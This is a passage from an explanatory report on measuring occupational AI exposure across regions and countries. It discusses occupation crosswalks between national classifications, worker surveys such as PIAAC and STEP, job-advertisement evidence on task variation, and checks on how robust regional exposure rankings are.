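Because Italy translated O*NET's questions, researchers can test how much matching occupations between the two countries' classifications affects the scores. In *Reliability of O*NET physical exposures between Italian and US databases*, d'Errico, Gallo and colleagues compared Italian and US ratings of 21 physical aspects of work, such as manual dexterity, time spent standing and exposure to vibration.

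The researchers linked the jobs in two ways. Official crosswalks joined 684 American and 586 Italian codes through 281 ISCO-08 groups, which left out nearly 30% of each country's codes. Separately, a specialist in job classification found 258 pairs of occupations that corresponded one to one. The researchers then calculated intraclass correlations, calling agreement poor below 0.50, moderate from 0.50 to 0.75 and good above that. They repeated the analysis with an adjustment for country, in case one country's ratings were higher throughout.

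| How the jobs were linked | Good | Moderate | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through ISCO-08 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| Through ISCO-08, adjusted for country | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| One to one | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| One to one, adjusted for country | 11 | 9 | 1 |

With one-to-one matching, agreement was moderate to good for 14 of the 21 items, compared with eight through ISCO-08. Both analyses use the same two sets of survey answers, so the work itself can't explain this improvement. Either the crosswalk lowered agreement, or the 258 pairs were easier to match. d'Errico and colleagues found that the American jobs in the two analyses were spread similarly across broad occupational groups. This makes a selection effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because within each broad group the specialist may have found pairs most easily among jobs that are alike everywhere.

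A mistake in the data may also explain part of the gap. Grouping the same jobs differently can blur the differences between them, but it shouldn't change the averages much. The American averages barely differ between the two analyses, yet the Italian average for dynamic strength is 2.68 in one and 0.81 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 7. Two Italian averages in the ISCO-08 analysis, 0.88 and 0.80, are below 1, the lowest possible value on their scale. The rank correlation between the countries' ratings of computer use is 0.81 when occupations are matched one to one, but −0.60 when they are matched through ISCO-08. A poor crosswalk could weaken the correlation, but it is hard to see how one could reverse it.

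The study is therefore good evidence that the two countries' ratings agree fairly well when jobs correspond closely, but weaker evidence of how much a crosswalk reduces that agreement.

Even for occupations that match one-to-one, the American and Italian ratings agree more closely on the order of jobs than on their level. For general physical activity, the rank correlation is 0.78, but the unadjusted intraclass correlation is only 0.18, because the American average is 3.03 and the Italian average is 1.26. d'Errico and colleagues can't tell whether American jobs are more physical or Americans answer the question differently.

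Using each country's own ratings would avoid crosswalks, but the resulting scores may not be comparable. The Italian average for computer use is only slightly below the American one (2.59 and 2.93). Suppose an index weighted computer use and physical activity by their average ratings in each country, with invented automatability scores of 0.9 for computer use and 0.1 for physical activity. The average job would score 0.49 in the United States and 0.64 in Italy. Italian work would appear much more exposed, possibly only because Italians give lower ratings to physical effort.

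The comparison also covers physical conditions, not skills such as writing or negotiating. Agreement was good (0.78) on computer use, the item closest to what language models affect. But there was no agreement on the importance of repeating the same tasks, an item whose examples include key entry and checking ledger entries. Those are typical tasks for a bookkeeping clerk, so the results for standing and vibration are weak evidence of how well ratings of clerical work would transfer.

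### Matching descriptions instead of codes

A different approach is to match descriptions of work rather than occupations. Carbonero, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Markets in Developing Countries*, developed one such method for Lao PDR and Viet Nam, and a journal published it in 2023. It uses workers' answers to the STEP survey to find out what each occupation involves locally:

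1. They start from the scores that Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave to O*NET's 2,069 detailed work activities for suitability for machine learning.
2. A language model called SBERT turns each activity and each survey question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers use these to calculate how similar every activity is to every question.
3. Each question q gets the average score of all activities k, weighted by similarity: a(q) = Σ sim(k,q) · a(k) / Σ sim(k,q).
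4. An occupation's score is the average of the question scores, weighted by how much its workers in that country report using each skill.

The researchers also compare each question with an activity's broader category so that the language model does not confuse words with several meanings. This distinguishes preparing forms in an office from positioning forms, or moulds, on a building site.

The method partly drops the assumption that an occupation involves the same work in every country, since farmers in the two countries can get different scores if they report using different skills. It still assumes that a given activity is equally automatable everywhere.

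The averaging in step 3 pulls scores closer together. If a question has a similarity of 0.9 to an activity that scores 0.8, and 0.5 to one that scores 0.2, its score is 0.59, well below that of the more relevant activity. The full calculation covers all 2,069 activities for every question. Carbonero and colleagues acknowledge that this substantially reduces the spread of scores within occupations, though they argue that the relative positions of occupations can still be interpreted. The results are therefore better suited to ranking occupations than to comparing their level of exposure with American figures. STEP also measures only 32 skills, so a few questions on reading, writing and computer use have to cover many different office activities.

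Carbonero and colleagues also tried an ordinary crosswalk from SOC to ISCO-08. It produced no clear patterns and no clear difference between the two countries, which they attribute to noise. The comparison is not decisive, because an ordinary crosswalk gives an occupation the same score in both countries by design and so could not have shown a difference in the scores. A clearer pattern is also not necessarily more accurate, and checking its accuracy would require an independent measure of exposure in the two countries.

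The samples may also differ. The title of the journal version, *The impact of artificial intelligence on labor markets in developing countries*, also includes the words "Lao PDR and urban Viet Nam". If the Lao sample includes rural areas and the Vietnamese one doesn't, some of the difference between the countries is due to comparing rural areas with cities.

Arntz and colleagues (2016, 2017) had earlier used PIAAC for a similar purpose. They estimated how American automation scores vary with the characteristics of workers and their jobs, then used that relationship to predict scores in other countries. They still needed a crosswalk to attach the American scores to PIAAC, which identified occupations only by two-digit ISCO codes. There are only about 40 of these codes, so each person in the survey could match many American occupations with different scores. Carbonero and colleagues add that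 regression predictions vary less than the original scores, which tends to make jobs look more alike than they are.

The ILO notes that such methods extend coverage to more countries but add uncertainty, partly because some of the surveys are old.

### What studies in Denmark and Britain gave up

Analysts in richer countries usually keep the American scores and either limit their study to occupations that match well or cover all workers and accept doubtful matches.

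Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, limited their study to eleven occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They surveyed Danish workers in these occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. To be included, an occupation needed at least one O*NET task that a chatbot could greatly speed up, a well-defined set of ISCO codes, and enough workers for statistical analysis.

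ISCO codes alone did not always identify the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied. According to the supplement to their earlier paper, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, they identified financial advisers by combining an ISCO code with an industry code, and primary school teachers by adding both industry and education codes. Even then, the occupation that workers reported matched the official register for only 87% of respondents on average, and for 68% of human resources professionals. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the mismatches mostly to the register, because firms often don't update an employee's code after a change of job. A crosswalk can't correct these errors because they occur before it is applied.

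Lund and colleagues cite this study as an example of the American taxonomy narrowing what researchers can examine. The need for clean matches does partly explain the short list of occupations, but the study was also meant to cover only highly exposed ones. The restriction does little harm to the study's main purpose, which was to compare workers who use chatbots with similar workers who don't. It would be a serious problem for a regional exposure figure, which needs a score for nearly everyone. In a separate analysis, Statistics Denmark merged the American AIOE scores with its administrative data to study the Danish labour market as a whole.

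In the United Kingdom, Pedro Serôdio, an economist writing for the think tank Centre for British Progress, also covered the whole labour market. According to Lund and colleagues, he used the scores of Eloundou and colleagues as one of four exposure measures and converted them from American SOC codes to the UK's SOC 2020, which has different codes despite the shared name. The conversion let him include occupations that a strict matching rule would have excluded, but he had to assume that the matched occupations were equivalent.

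Serôdio's later update, *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, compared an occupation more exposed than 90% of others with one more exposed than only 10%. Employment in the first grew between 1.7% and 6.1% faster after ChatGPT's launch, depending on the exposure measure. It is reassuring that every measure shows faster growth, but the range may not include the error from the crosswalk. Measures that use the same crosswalk share its wrong matches, so they can agree and still be wrong. Trying several crosswalks with one measure would be a better test.

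Other British studies have converted scores differently. A government report, *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training*, applied the American AIOE scores using a mapping between SOC 2020 and O*NET from the National Foundation for Educational Research and two universities. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026), in *London’s workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, used the ILO's scores for tasks listed under ISCO codes. This avoided converting American SOC codes to ISCO-08, but he still had to adapt the scores to SOC 2020.

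### When a classification changes

Classifications also change over time. ISCO-08 replaced a version from 1988, the United States revised its SOC in 2010 and 2018, and the UK replaced SOC 2010 with SOC 2020. Each revision can make exposure figures from before and after it hard to compare.

Suppose a country's old classification combined the two occupations with scores of 0.7 and 0.2, and an analyst gave the group the equally weighted score of 0.45. A new version then separates them, and the analyst finds that three quarters of the workers are in the less exposed occupation, which lowers the combined score to 0.325. If the two occupations make up 4% of the workforce, measured national exposure drops by half a percentage point in the year of the revision, although nobody has changed jobs. This drop is small, but a revision affects many groups at once, and a country's real mix of jobs usually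 changes slowly from year to year.

One remedy is to merge codes until the old and new versions have the same groups. This keeps the series consistent but loses the detail the revision added. If the statistics office has coded one sample of workers under both versions, the analyst can instead estimate how each old group divides among the new ones. The estimate works best for years close to the sample, because the proportions may have been different earlier.

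Errors can accumulate when scores have to be converted between versions of a classification as well as between countries. In one comparison of French and American ratings, French codes were converted to the 1988 version of ISCO, then to ISCO-08, and finally to the American SOC. d'Errico and colleagues suggest that these steps may have reduced the agreement between the two countries' ratings. If each step placed 90% of workers correctly, and the mistakes were independent and never corrected each other, about 73% of workers would end up in the right occupation.

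## Does the same occupation involve the same work in different places?

Even a perfect crosswalk ensures only that two groups of workers have the same occupation code. If bookkeeping clerks in Denver and Nairobi share a code but do different work, a single exposure score will be wrong for at least one group. The same could be true of clerks in Denver and in rural Colorado. O*NET's ratings are national, so they cannot show whether the work differs between places. Researchers therefore use job advertisements to study differences within a country, and surveys with similar questions to compare workers across many countries.

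### Large and small labour markets in the United States

Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum (2024), in *The Geography of Job Tasks*, analysed 6.3 million online job advertisements from January 2012 to March 2017. They sorted American commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market, into ten size classes with about equal employment. In each advertisement they counted the distinct words linked to a type of task, such as non-routine analysis, per 1,000 words of text. They then compared the largest zones with the smallest, once across all advertisements and once among advertisements with the same six-digit SOC code. The gaps are in standard deviations:

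| Type of task | Gap, all advertisements | Gap within occupations | Share within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | +0.30 | +0.05 | 16% |
| Non-routine interactive | +0.24 | +0.06 | 26% |
| Routine manual | −0.18 | −0.09 | 53% |

Differences in occupation mix are about five times as large as differences in work content for analytic tasks, about three times as large for interactive tasks, and roughly the same size for routine manual tasks. Software requirements come closest to fitting the assumption that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. Advertisements in the smallest zones mention 0.09 technologies on average and those in the largest mention 0.15 more, but only 12% of that gap remains within occupations.

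Mix and content also work in the same direction for all three types of task. An index with fixed scores would therefore tend to put large cities and small towns in the right order but make them look too similar. If a share w of the true gap lies within occupations, the index shows only the rest, so

true gap = published gap / (1 − w)

A published gap of 0.10 would mean a true gap of 0.12 if exposure varied between places as analytic tasks do, and 0.21 if it varied as routine manual tasks do. Exposure to language models probably varies more like analytic tasks. It could also vary less than either, because differences in tasks can offset each other. For example, an accountant in a large city may do more analysis, which raises exposure, but spend more time with clients, which lowers it.

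Atalay and colleagues also checked how well O*NET captures the part of the gap that comes from occupation mix. They gave every advertisement the average for its occupation, so that only the mix could differ between zones, and compared the resulting gaps with those based on O*NET's ratings. The gaps were very similar, so national ratings seem to capture this part well.

The assumption that an occupation involves the same work everywhere is weakest for jobs that require a college degree. Among these jobs, analytic and interactive tasks are much more common in large zones than in small ones, while among jobs that require only a high school diploma there is little difference. Software requirements follow the same pattern. This is a problem for AI exposure indexes because they give many graduate occupations their highest scores.

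Advertisements are an imperfect record of work. The phrases most typical of small zones include "skating carhop" and "drive-in employees", which look like the standard text of one restaurant chain. Some of the measured difference may therefore reflect only where particular chains advertise. On the other hand, sorting places by size misses any difference between places of the same size.

Pay data offer some evidence that the differences are real. Workers in the largest zones earn about 32% more than workers in the same occupations in the smallest. Atalay and colleagues find that differences in interactive tasks, software and how specialised the jobs are statistically account for a fifth of this premium. Large cities may also attract more able workers, so the link between tasks and pay need not be causal.

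### Industry, education and age

An occupation's work could also vary by industry, as in the example of clerks in hospitals and construction firms, but the evidence on this is fairly reassuring. Jimenez Martinez, Villani and colleagues (2026), writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied the tasks of individual workers in 22 countries. They found that occupation was the main systematic source of differences in tasks and that industry played only a marginal role. Their data came from a special module of the 2022 European Labour Force Survey, which covered task content, digital devices, repetitiveness and autonomy (Eurofound, 2025).

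If that holds for exposure too, a single score for clerks causes little error in comparisons between industries. But the study groups tasks into four broad dimensions, such as information processing and social tasks. Two clerks can process equal amounts of information while one types invoices and the other settles disputed bills, and a language model might be much better at typing the invoices than at settling the disputes.

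AI exposure also varies with education and age within occupations. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) calculates an exposure score for each worker in a set of international surveys, based on what the workers said they do. Among people in the same two-digit ISCO occupation, graduates scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than those with only primary education, and those with secondary education scored 0.18 higher. Workers aged 16 to 24 scored 0.20 lower than those aged 25 to 34. Age is only a rough stand-in for seniority, but the result suggests that junior and senior workers in the same occupation do somewhat different work.

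These differences affect regional comparisons only if regions employ different kinds of people in the same occupation. Suppose graduates make up 60% of an occupation's workers in a university city and 40% in a mill town, and the rest have secondary education. The city's workers would score about 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.04 standard deviations higher on average, a small difference.

Measuring regional differences directly requires larger surveys than most countries have. *Nine Raters, One Index* builds a British AI index from workers' own ratings of their tasks. Those ratings could in principle show whether clerks in London and Wales do the same work, but splitting the sample across ten regions would leave only one or two workers per detailed occupation in each. If clerks' individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two regions would take about 30 clerks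 in each.

### What workers report in different countries

The main evidence for comparing countries comes from the OECD's PIAAC and the World Bank's STEP surveys, in which workers answer questions about their own jobs. PIAAC respondents report, for example, how often they give presentations, do physical work for long periods, fill in forms or use a spreadsheet. They also take literacy and numeracy tests. Scores can therefore differ between accountants in the same country, and average scores for accountants can differ between countries.

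The two surveys are hard to combine. Most PIAAC questions use a scale, while most STEP questions allow only yes or no. STEP covers only urban workers, so studies that combine the surveys usually leave out agriculture in all countries. Missing answers are also a serious problem. *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* (Caunedo, Keller and Shin, 2022) reports that 38% of STEP answers about reading are missing on average, and 63% in Ghana, compared with less than 1% in PIAAC.

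Neither survey asks about the specific tasks of each occupation. The WageIndicator web survey, described in *What do workers do?*, did ask about them in 13 countries between 2013 and 2015. Respondents saw the task list for their own ISCO occupation and marked how often they did each task. The survey collected 33,678 completed lists for 427 occupations, or about six per occupation in each country. An earlier web survey, described in *Comparing tasks of 160 occupations across eight European countries* (2014), collected 4,197 ratings, or about three per occupation in each country. With so few responses, these surveys can show that workers' reports are usable, but they can hardly show whether, for example, Dutch and Belgian bookkeepers do the same work.

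Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn made the best-known early use of PIAAC in 2016. Frey and Osborne's occupation scores had put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation. Using the tasks workers themselves reported, Arntz and colleagues estimated that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 OECD countries, with national estimates ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

Both estimates count jobs with an automation probability above 0.7, so they are sensitive to variation within occupations. If an occupation averages 0.75, a method with one score per occupation counts all its workers. If half of those workers score 0.85 and half score 0.65, a method with one score per worker counts only half. Variation can also raise the count, because some workers in an occupation that averages 0.65 may exceed 0.7.

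Arntz and colleagues also predicted workers' scores with a regression, which narrows the spread of the scores, so the drop from 47% to 9% is probably not due only to variation in what workers do. They were right that people in one occupation do different things, but their study is weak evidence of how much that matters. Nor does it measure current exposure well, because the underlying scores reflect what experts in 2013 expected of technology.

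### Occupation mix and work content across countries

Caunedo and colleagues measured how task content varies with national income across 42 countries. To make the two surveys comparable, they relied on questions about computer use at work, which both surveys ask in identical form and nearly everyone answers:

1. In the PIAAC countries, they averaged workers' answers into categories such as reading or guiding others, separately for each broad occupation.
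2. For each occupation o, they estimated how a category varies between countries c with computer use: Read(o,c) = α(o) + β(o) · Computer(o,c).
3. They applied that relationship to the computer answers in STEP to predict the task content of occupations in poorer countries.

They then split each country's distance from the international average into two parts, one due to work content and the other to occupation mix. The table gives the change, in US standard deviations, associated with income per head 2.7 times as high (one natural log unit). A small interaction between the two parts makes up the remainder.

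| Type of task | Total | Work content | Occupation mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | +0.45 | +0.27 | +0.19 |
| Non-routine interpersonal | +0.51 | +0.32 | +0.19 |
| Routine manual | −0.44 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Routine cognitive | −0.19 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.13 |

Work content explains about 60% of the relationship with income for the first three types. When Caunedo and colleagues instead applied O*NET's ratings to every country, analytic and interpersonal work rose less than a third as steeply with income. The work of managers, professionals and technicians differed most between rich and poor countries.

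Routine cognitive tasks, which include much clerical work, are the exception. The difference in their content is too small to distinguish from zero, so a bookkeeping clerk's job may transfer better than a manager's. In the comparison with O*NET, however, routine cognitive work clearly falls as income rises under the country-specific ratings, while it hardly varies with income under O*NET's. Caunedo and colleagues explain that the two calculations use different benchmarks, the average of all countries in one and the United States in the other. The conclusion for clerical work is therefore less secure than for other work.

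For the poorer countries, the measure of job content effectively measures computer use. The method assumes that a professional in Ghana who uses a computer as much as one in Ecuador also reads and plans as much. Caunedo and colleagues tested this by letting the relationship between computer use and other tasks vary with national income, and the predictions barely changed. The predictions also correlate strongly with what STEP respondents said about their tasks. These results make the assumption reasonable, though the many missing answers on reading weaken the comparison with STEP responses.

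### An exposure index for 108 countries

Lewandowski and colleagues adapted the ability-based AIOE to workers' own reports. Besides PIAAC and STEP, they used a survey of urban workers in China.

1. They kept 35 of O*NET's 52 abilities, dropping those with a weak link both to AI and to the survey questions. The AIOE barely changes with the shorter list (a correlation of 0.98).
2. Using American PIAAC data, they regressed each ability's weight in an occupation on workers' answers: Y(j,o) = Σ β(j,n) · Q(i,n) + error. Here Y(j,o) is O*NET's importance rating times its level rating for ability j in occupation o, and Q(i,n) is worker i's answer to question n. Each ability uses between three and eight of 18 questions.
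3. They applied the American coefficients to workers everywhere. A worker's exposure is the sum over abilities of A(j) · Σ β(j,n) · Q(i,n), divided by the number of relevant abilities, where A(j) is the AI score of ability j in the AIOE.
4. They set the American average to 0 and the American standard deviation to 1.

In the United States, the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the original AIOE across two-digit occupations. The method therefore closely reproduces the original US ranking, while allowing an occupation's score to differ between countries. It still assumes that the same answer to a question implies the same abilities in every country.

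When everyone in an occupation gets the same AIOE score, average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 standard deviations below the American level. Measuring exposure from workers' own tasks widens the gap to about 0.8. The paper's abstract gives the same figure for the gap between low-income and high-income countries.

Lewandowski and colleagues attribute 78% of the variance between the 53 surveyed countries to work content, 31% to occupation mix, and −9% to an interaction between the two. The paper's introduction gives 22% for occupation mix, which equals the sum of the occupation-mix and interaction figures.

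Occupation mix still seems to matter more than content in a comparison between the poorest countries and the United States. Fixed scores already produce 0.5 of the 0.8 gap, so content adds about 0.3, or three eighths. The 78% is higher because it describes variance across all the surveyed countries, including rich ones that have a similar mix of occupations and so differ almost only in content.

The measure also depends on the format of the survey questions. When Lewandowski and colleagues reduced the PIAAC answers to the simpler form that STEP uses, the rank correlation between the two versions of the country averages was only 0.69, so a country's exact rank means little. The averages are also limited because they leave out farmers, who are a large part of the workforce in many poor countries.

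Lewandowski and colleagues predicted each occupation's score in another 55 countries, which had no surveys, from GDP per head, internet use, urbanisation and similar indicators. Caunedo and colleagues had criticised an earlier paper by Lewandowski and others for using GDP to adjust task measures and then studying how those measures relate to GDP. The criticism also applies to the scores for these 55 countries, which rise with income partly because income was used to predict them. It does not affect the 78%, which comes only from surveyed countries.

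The estimates, combined with employment data for 94 countries, put 59% of the most exposed quarter of the world's workers in high-income countries, which have 26% of all workers. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have 40% of all workers but 17% of the most exposed quarter. A global map based on American scores would overstate exposure in those countries.

Lewandowski and colleagues find that computer use explains between 24% and 45% of the variation in work content between countries, more than any other factor in most of their models. Part of this link comes from the measure itself, because three of the 18 questions ask about email, spreadsheets and programming, so a worker without a computer scores low almost by definition. A low score is sensible if exposure means what AI could do in the job as it is now, but it may rise quickly once an employer buys computers.

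The work within an occupation also changes over time. Thirteen high-income countries have detailed data from both the 2010s and the 2020s, and average exposure rose in all except Hungary. Changes in occupation mix contributed little, so an index with fixed scores for each occupation would have missed most of the increase.

### How broad is an occupation?

Content seems to matter much more between countries than between American cities, surely in part because countries differ more in technology and schooling. But the studies also define occupations differently. Atalay and colleagues compare jobs within six-digit SOC codes, of which there are several hundred. Lewandowski and colleagues mostly use about 40 two-digit groups, and Caunedo and colleagues use nine broad ones.

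In a broad group, a difference in occupation mix can pass for a difference in content. Suppose that "professionals" consist of engineers with a score of 0.7 and teachers with a score of 0.4, and that both do identical work everywhere:

| | Engineers | Teachers | Average score of professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 75% | 25% | 0.625 |
| Country B | 25% | 75% | 0.475 |

A study with data only on the group would report a content difference of 0.15, but an analyst with detailed employment figures could account for all of it using fixed scores. The 60% and 78% therefore probably overstate what such an analyst would miss. Caunedo and colleagues got similar results when they predicted task content for two-digit groups, which is slightly reassuring, but those groups are still broad. One, for example, covers all "legal, social and cultural professionals".

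The share for American cities could be off in the same direction. If some advertisements have the wrong occupation code, a comparison within codes still includes some differences between occupations.

### The same task under different conditions

Two countries could also differ in exposure even if their workers do identical tasks. Software can process invoices that suppliers send in a standard digital form, but it can hardly process handwritten ones. The *Global Automation Atlas* measures this kind of difference. It used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to rate 18,797 O*NET tasks for each of 124 countries, which produced 2.33 million labels. For each label, the model received the task's title and the country's name, and rated from 0 to 3 how far current technology could take over the task there at acceptable quality and cost.

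A task counts as exposed if technology could take over a meaningful part of it (level 2) or most of it (level 3). The share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures cover every kind of automation, including robots and ordinary software, so they are not comparable with AI exposure scores. They are also calculated from the same task list for every country, so they don't measure how much of the work people do there is exposed.

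American labels would overstate automation exposure in poor countries. In low-income economies, 43.2% of task labels are "exposed" under American conditions but "unexposed" under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. The ranking of occupations by exposure is more stable. Its median rank correlation with the American ranking is 0.95 among high-income countries and 0.76 among low-income ones. Clerical work counts as exposed even in low-income settings, which fits Lewandowski and colleagues' finding that clerical workers are the most exposed group at every income level.

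The *Atlas* therefore keeps tasks fixed across countries and varies how automatable they are, whereas the survey studies vary the tasks and keep each task's link to AI fixed. A bookkeeping clerk in Kenya may both do different tasks and work with different records than clerks elsewhere. Adding the two adjustments together could count some differences twice, because low computer use lowers exposure in both.

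### What validates a label for one country?

A language model could produce plausible labels for South Sudan just from the fact that the country is poor. The researchers therefore tested whether the country-specific labels predict what firms do, leaving out one country each time they fitted the predictive model.

A World Bank survey covered firms in 12 countries, from Ethiopia to Korea. In 11 of them, country-specific labels predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did. The typical error fell from 13.1 to 11.4 points. In data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, adding the labels improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries, and the error fell from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points.

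Nearly all of this gain comes from broad differences between countries. With the averages for each country, industry and business function removed from the World Bank data, what remained of the labels explained less than 0.1% of the variation. In the European data, the corresponding correlation was −0.30. The *Atlas* itself says that these tests support the overall calibration of country scores but give little evidence about finer detail.

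The World Bank test is easy to pass because it compares against fixed scores that are the same in every country. Any measure that rose with national income would probably have beaten them. The European test is harder because its baseline already includes a measure of each country's readiness for AI.

Within 95 countries, people used Claude relatively more for the activities that the *Atlas* rates as more exposed in their country. The standardised association is about 0.2 for broad work activities but only 0.02 for single tasks. Across 23 European countries, exposure to physical automation in manufacturing also correlates with the share of manufacturers that use industrial robots, with a coefficient of 0.69.

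A second language model agreed with the *Atlas* 75% of the time on whether a task is exposed. The *Atlas* rates 41% of tasks as exposed, and two raters who each chose that share at random would agree about 51% of the time. The models' agreement is therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That is enough for national averages, where many independent mistakes cancel out, but not for a claim that software could handle a particular clerical task in Ghana and not in Senegal.

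### Evidence that American ratings do transfer

There is a good case that O*NET's ratings also apply to richer countries outside the United States. *Trends in Job Skill Demands in OECD Countries* (Handel, 2012) applied them to European employment data and tested at length whether doing so was legitimate.

Handel used the European Social Survey to calculate how much education workers in 17 countries said their occupations required. The occupation averages had a mean correlation of about 0.80 between countries. More than half of these averages came from only five to nine workers, and the noise from such small samples lowers correlations, so the true similarity is probably greater. In a separate international survey, ratings of occupations' physical demands also had an average correlation of 0.80 between countries. The correlation between two waves of that survey in the same country was only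 modestly higher, which suggests that another country's scores are nearly as good as a country's own scores from a different year.

O*NET matched British data well in these tests. British workers' reports of required education had a correlation of 0.88 with O*NET's figures and 0.87 with those from Britain's own skills survey. For skills that both O*NET and the British survey measure, the average correlation, weighted by occupation size, was 0.82, and it was 0.90 for physical demands.

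The results were weaker for other skills and countries. O*NET's ratings correlated with Canada's own at 0.69 for verbal skills, 0.53 for general cognitive skills and 0.50 for mathematics. Workers' reports of how varied their jobs are had an average correlation of only 0.50 across European countries. Handel suspects that variety is hard to measure, which may be right, but real differences in how countries organise work would also lower the correlation.

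Caunedo and colleagues respond that the similarity Handel found in Europe does not extend to a broader set of countries. The two findings are compatible because Handel compared mostly rich countries, and in the *Atlas* too, the ranking of occupations in rich countries is close to the American one.

Handel's evidence covers levels as well as order. In the European data, occupation alone explained 71% of the variation in average required education, and adding the country explained another 8%, so national levels differ, but not by much. Jimenez Martinez and colleagues find larger differences in tasks. In their data, national context matters more than workers' personal characteristics, workplace or industry. Two countries that require the same education for a job may therefore still organise the work differently.

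### How scores can correlate and still differ

A correlation ignores differences in level. Take the scores of clerks, nurses and builders from the earlier example, and suppose that in country Z every score is half the American one. Regions X and Y have the same occupation mixes as the two counties did:

| | Clerks | Nurses | Builders | Region X | Region Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American scores | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
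| True scores in country Z | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.155 | 0.05 |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1. An analyst who applies American scores to country Z will rank its regions correctly but will report twice their true exposure and twice the true gap between them. Region X will also look as exposed as an American county with the same mix of jobs, although the county's exposure is twice as high.

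The average squared difference between two sets of scores shows what a correlation omits:

average squared difference = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2 · s₁ · s₂ · (1 − r)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and r is their correlation. The correlation affects only the last term. In country Z that term is zero, so the entire difference comes from the other two terms. The Italian and American ratings of physical activity differed in much the same way, with a similar order of jobs but very different averages.

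Caunedo and colleagues found that, in every country they studied, O*NET's ratings imply more analytic and interpersonal work than workers themselves report. This was true even in the United States, whose jobs O*NET describes, so some of the difference must come from how the two sources measure work rather than from the work itself.

High correlations can also hide differences in a single occupation. In the earlier example, only the clerks' scores differed, at 0.6 in one county and 0.4 in the other. The correlation between the two counties' scores is 0.95, yet fixed scores miss more than a third of the true gap. The correlation stays high because clerks' and builders' scores are so far apart in both counties that the difference in clerks' work has little effect on it.

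## How can a regional comparison be checked before it is used?

An analyst can check for most weaknesses in a regional exposure figure before anyone acts on it. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the original files, because a comparison that fails those isn't worth the expense of a survey.

| Check | A bad result |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix and report the O*NET release, weights and employment year | A second analyst can't reproduce the figures, or places change order when only the release changes |
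| 2. Recompute with other weights and automatability scores | Places change order under an equally reasonable choice |
| 3. Simulate rating and sampling error | The leading place leads in little more than half of the runs |
| 4. Report a range of ranks for each place | Most of the ranges overlap |
| 5. Test the fixed-content assumption with a worker survey | Differences in work content are as large as the published gap |
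| 6. Compare with an outside outcome | The figures predict it no better than a count of office workers |

### Fixing the inputs

A tracker run by California's Employment Development Department (EDD) and the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, is a good example of the first check. It sorts unemployment insurance claims by the AI exposure of the claimant's occupation. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses employment weights from May 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so any later effect of AI on hiring can't alter them.

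They also publish an example of the weights, which lets a reader find a weak point. The claims data still use codes from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor. One code combines bookkeeping clerks, who score 0.80, with stock clerks, who score 0.18, and several other occupations. Everyone in the code gets the average score of 0.53, above the 0.49 cut-off for the high-exposure group. Stock clerks make up about 20% of the code's workers statewide. If they made up more than 30% in a region with many warehouses, and the other occupations kept the same proportions relative to each other, the correct average would fall below the cut-off, but the tracker would still count all of these workers as highly exposed.

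### Finding the scores that decide the order

Take county Y from the earlier example and a new county, Z, which also employs only clerks, nurses and builders:

| | Clerks | Nurses | Builders | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Share of workers in Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Share of workers in Z | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Difference (Z minus Y) | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.01 |
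| Score at which the counties tie | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | |

Z's figure is slightly higher. If another rater gives nurses 0.4 instead of 0.3, the figures become 0.34 for Y and 0.33 for Z, and the order reverses.

Because the gap depends only on differences in employment shares, an occupation with the same share of workers in both places drops out. If a tenth of the workers in each county were teachers, the order would be the same whether a rater gave teachers 0.2 or 0.8. Only occupations whose shares differ can affect it, and the analyst can calculate how far each of their scores would have to move to produce a tie:

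tie score(o) = E(o) − [R(Z) − R(Y)] / [s(Z,o) − s(Y,o)]

Y and Z would tie if the nurses' score were 0.3 − 0.01 / (−0.2) = 0.35. Raters usually disagree by well over 0.05, so the nurses' score isn't known precisely enough to rank the two regions. Changing only one of the other scores would also produce a tie if the clerks' score fell by 0.1 or the builders' score fell to zero.

With several hundred occupations, an analyst can sort them by how much each one's score would have to change to alter the comparison, then examine the few at the top of the list. But this tests one score at a time, and a new rater may shift the scores of all office jobs together, so the analyst also needs to rerun the comparison with complete sets of scores from other sources. Mouchel and colleagues suggest reporting the headline numbers of any index meant to guide policy under the plausible alternatives.

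Some regional comparisons change very little when they are recalculated with different occupation scores. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculated AI exposure for 141 countries using the ILO's occupation scores, and repeated the calculation with two sets of scores built on American classifications. The two new country rankings correlated with the original at 0.993 and 0.990.

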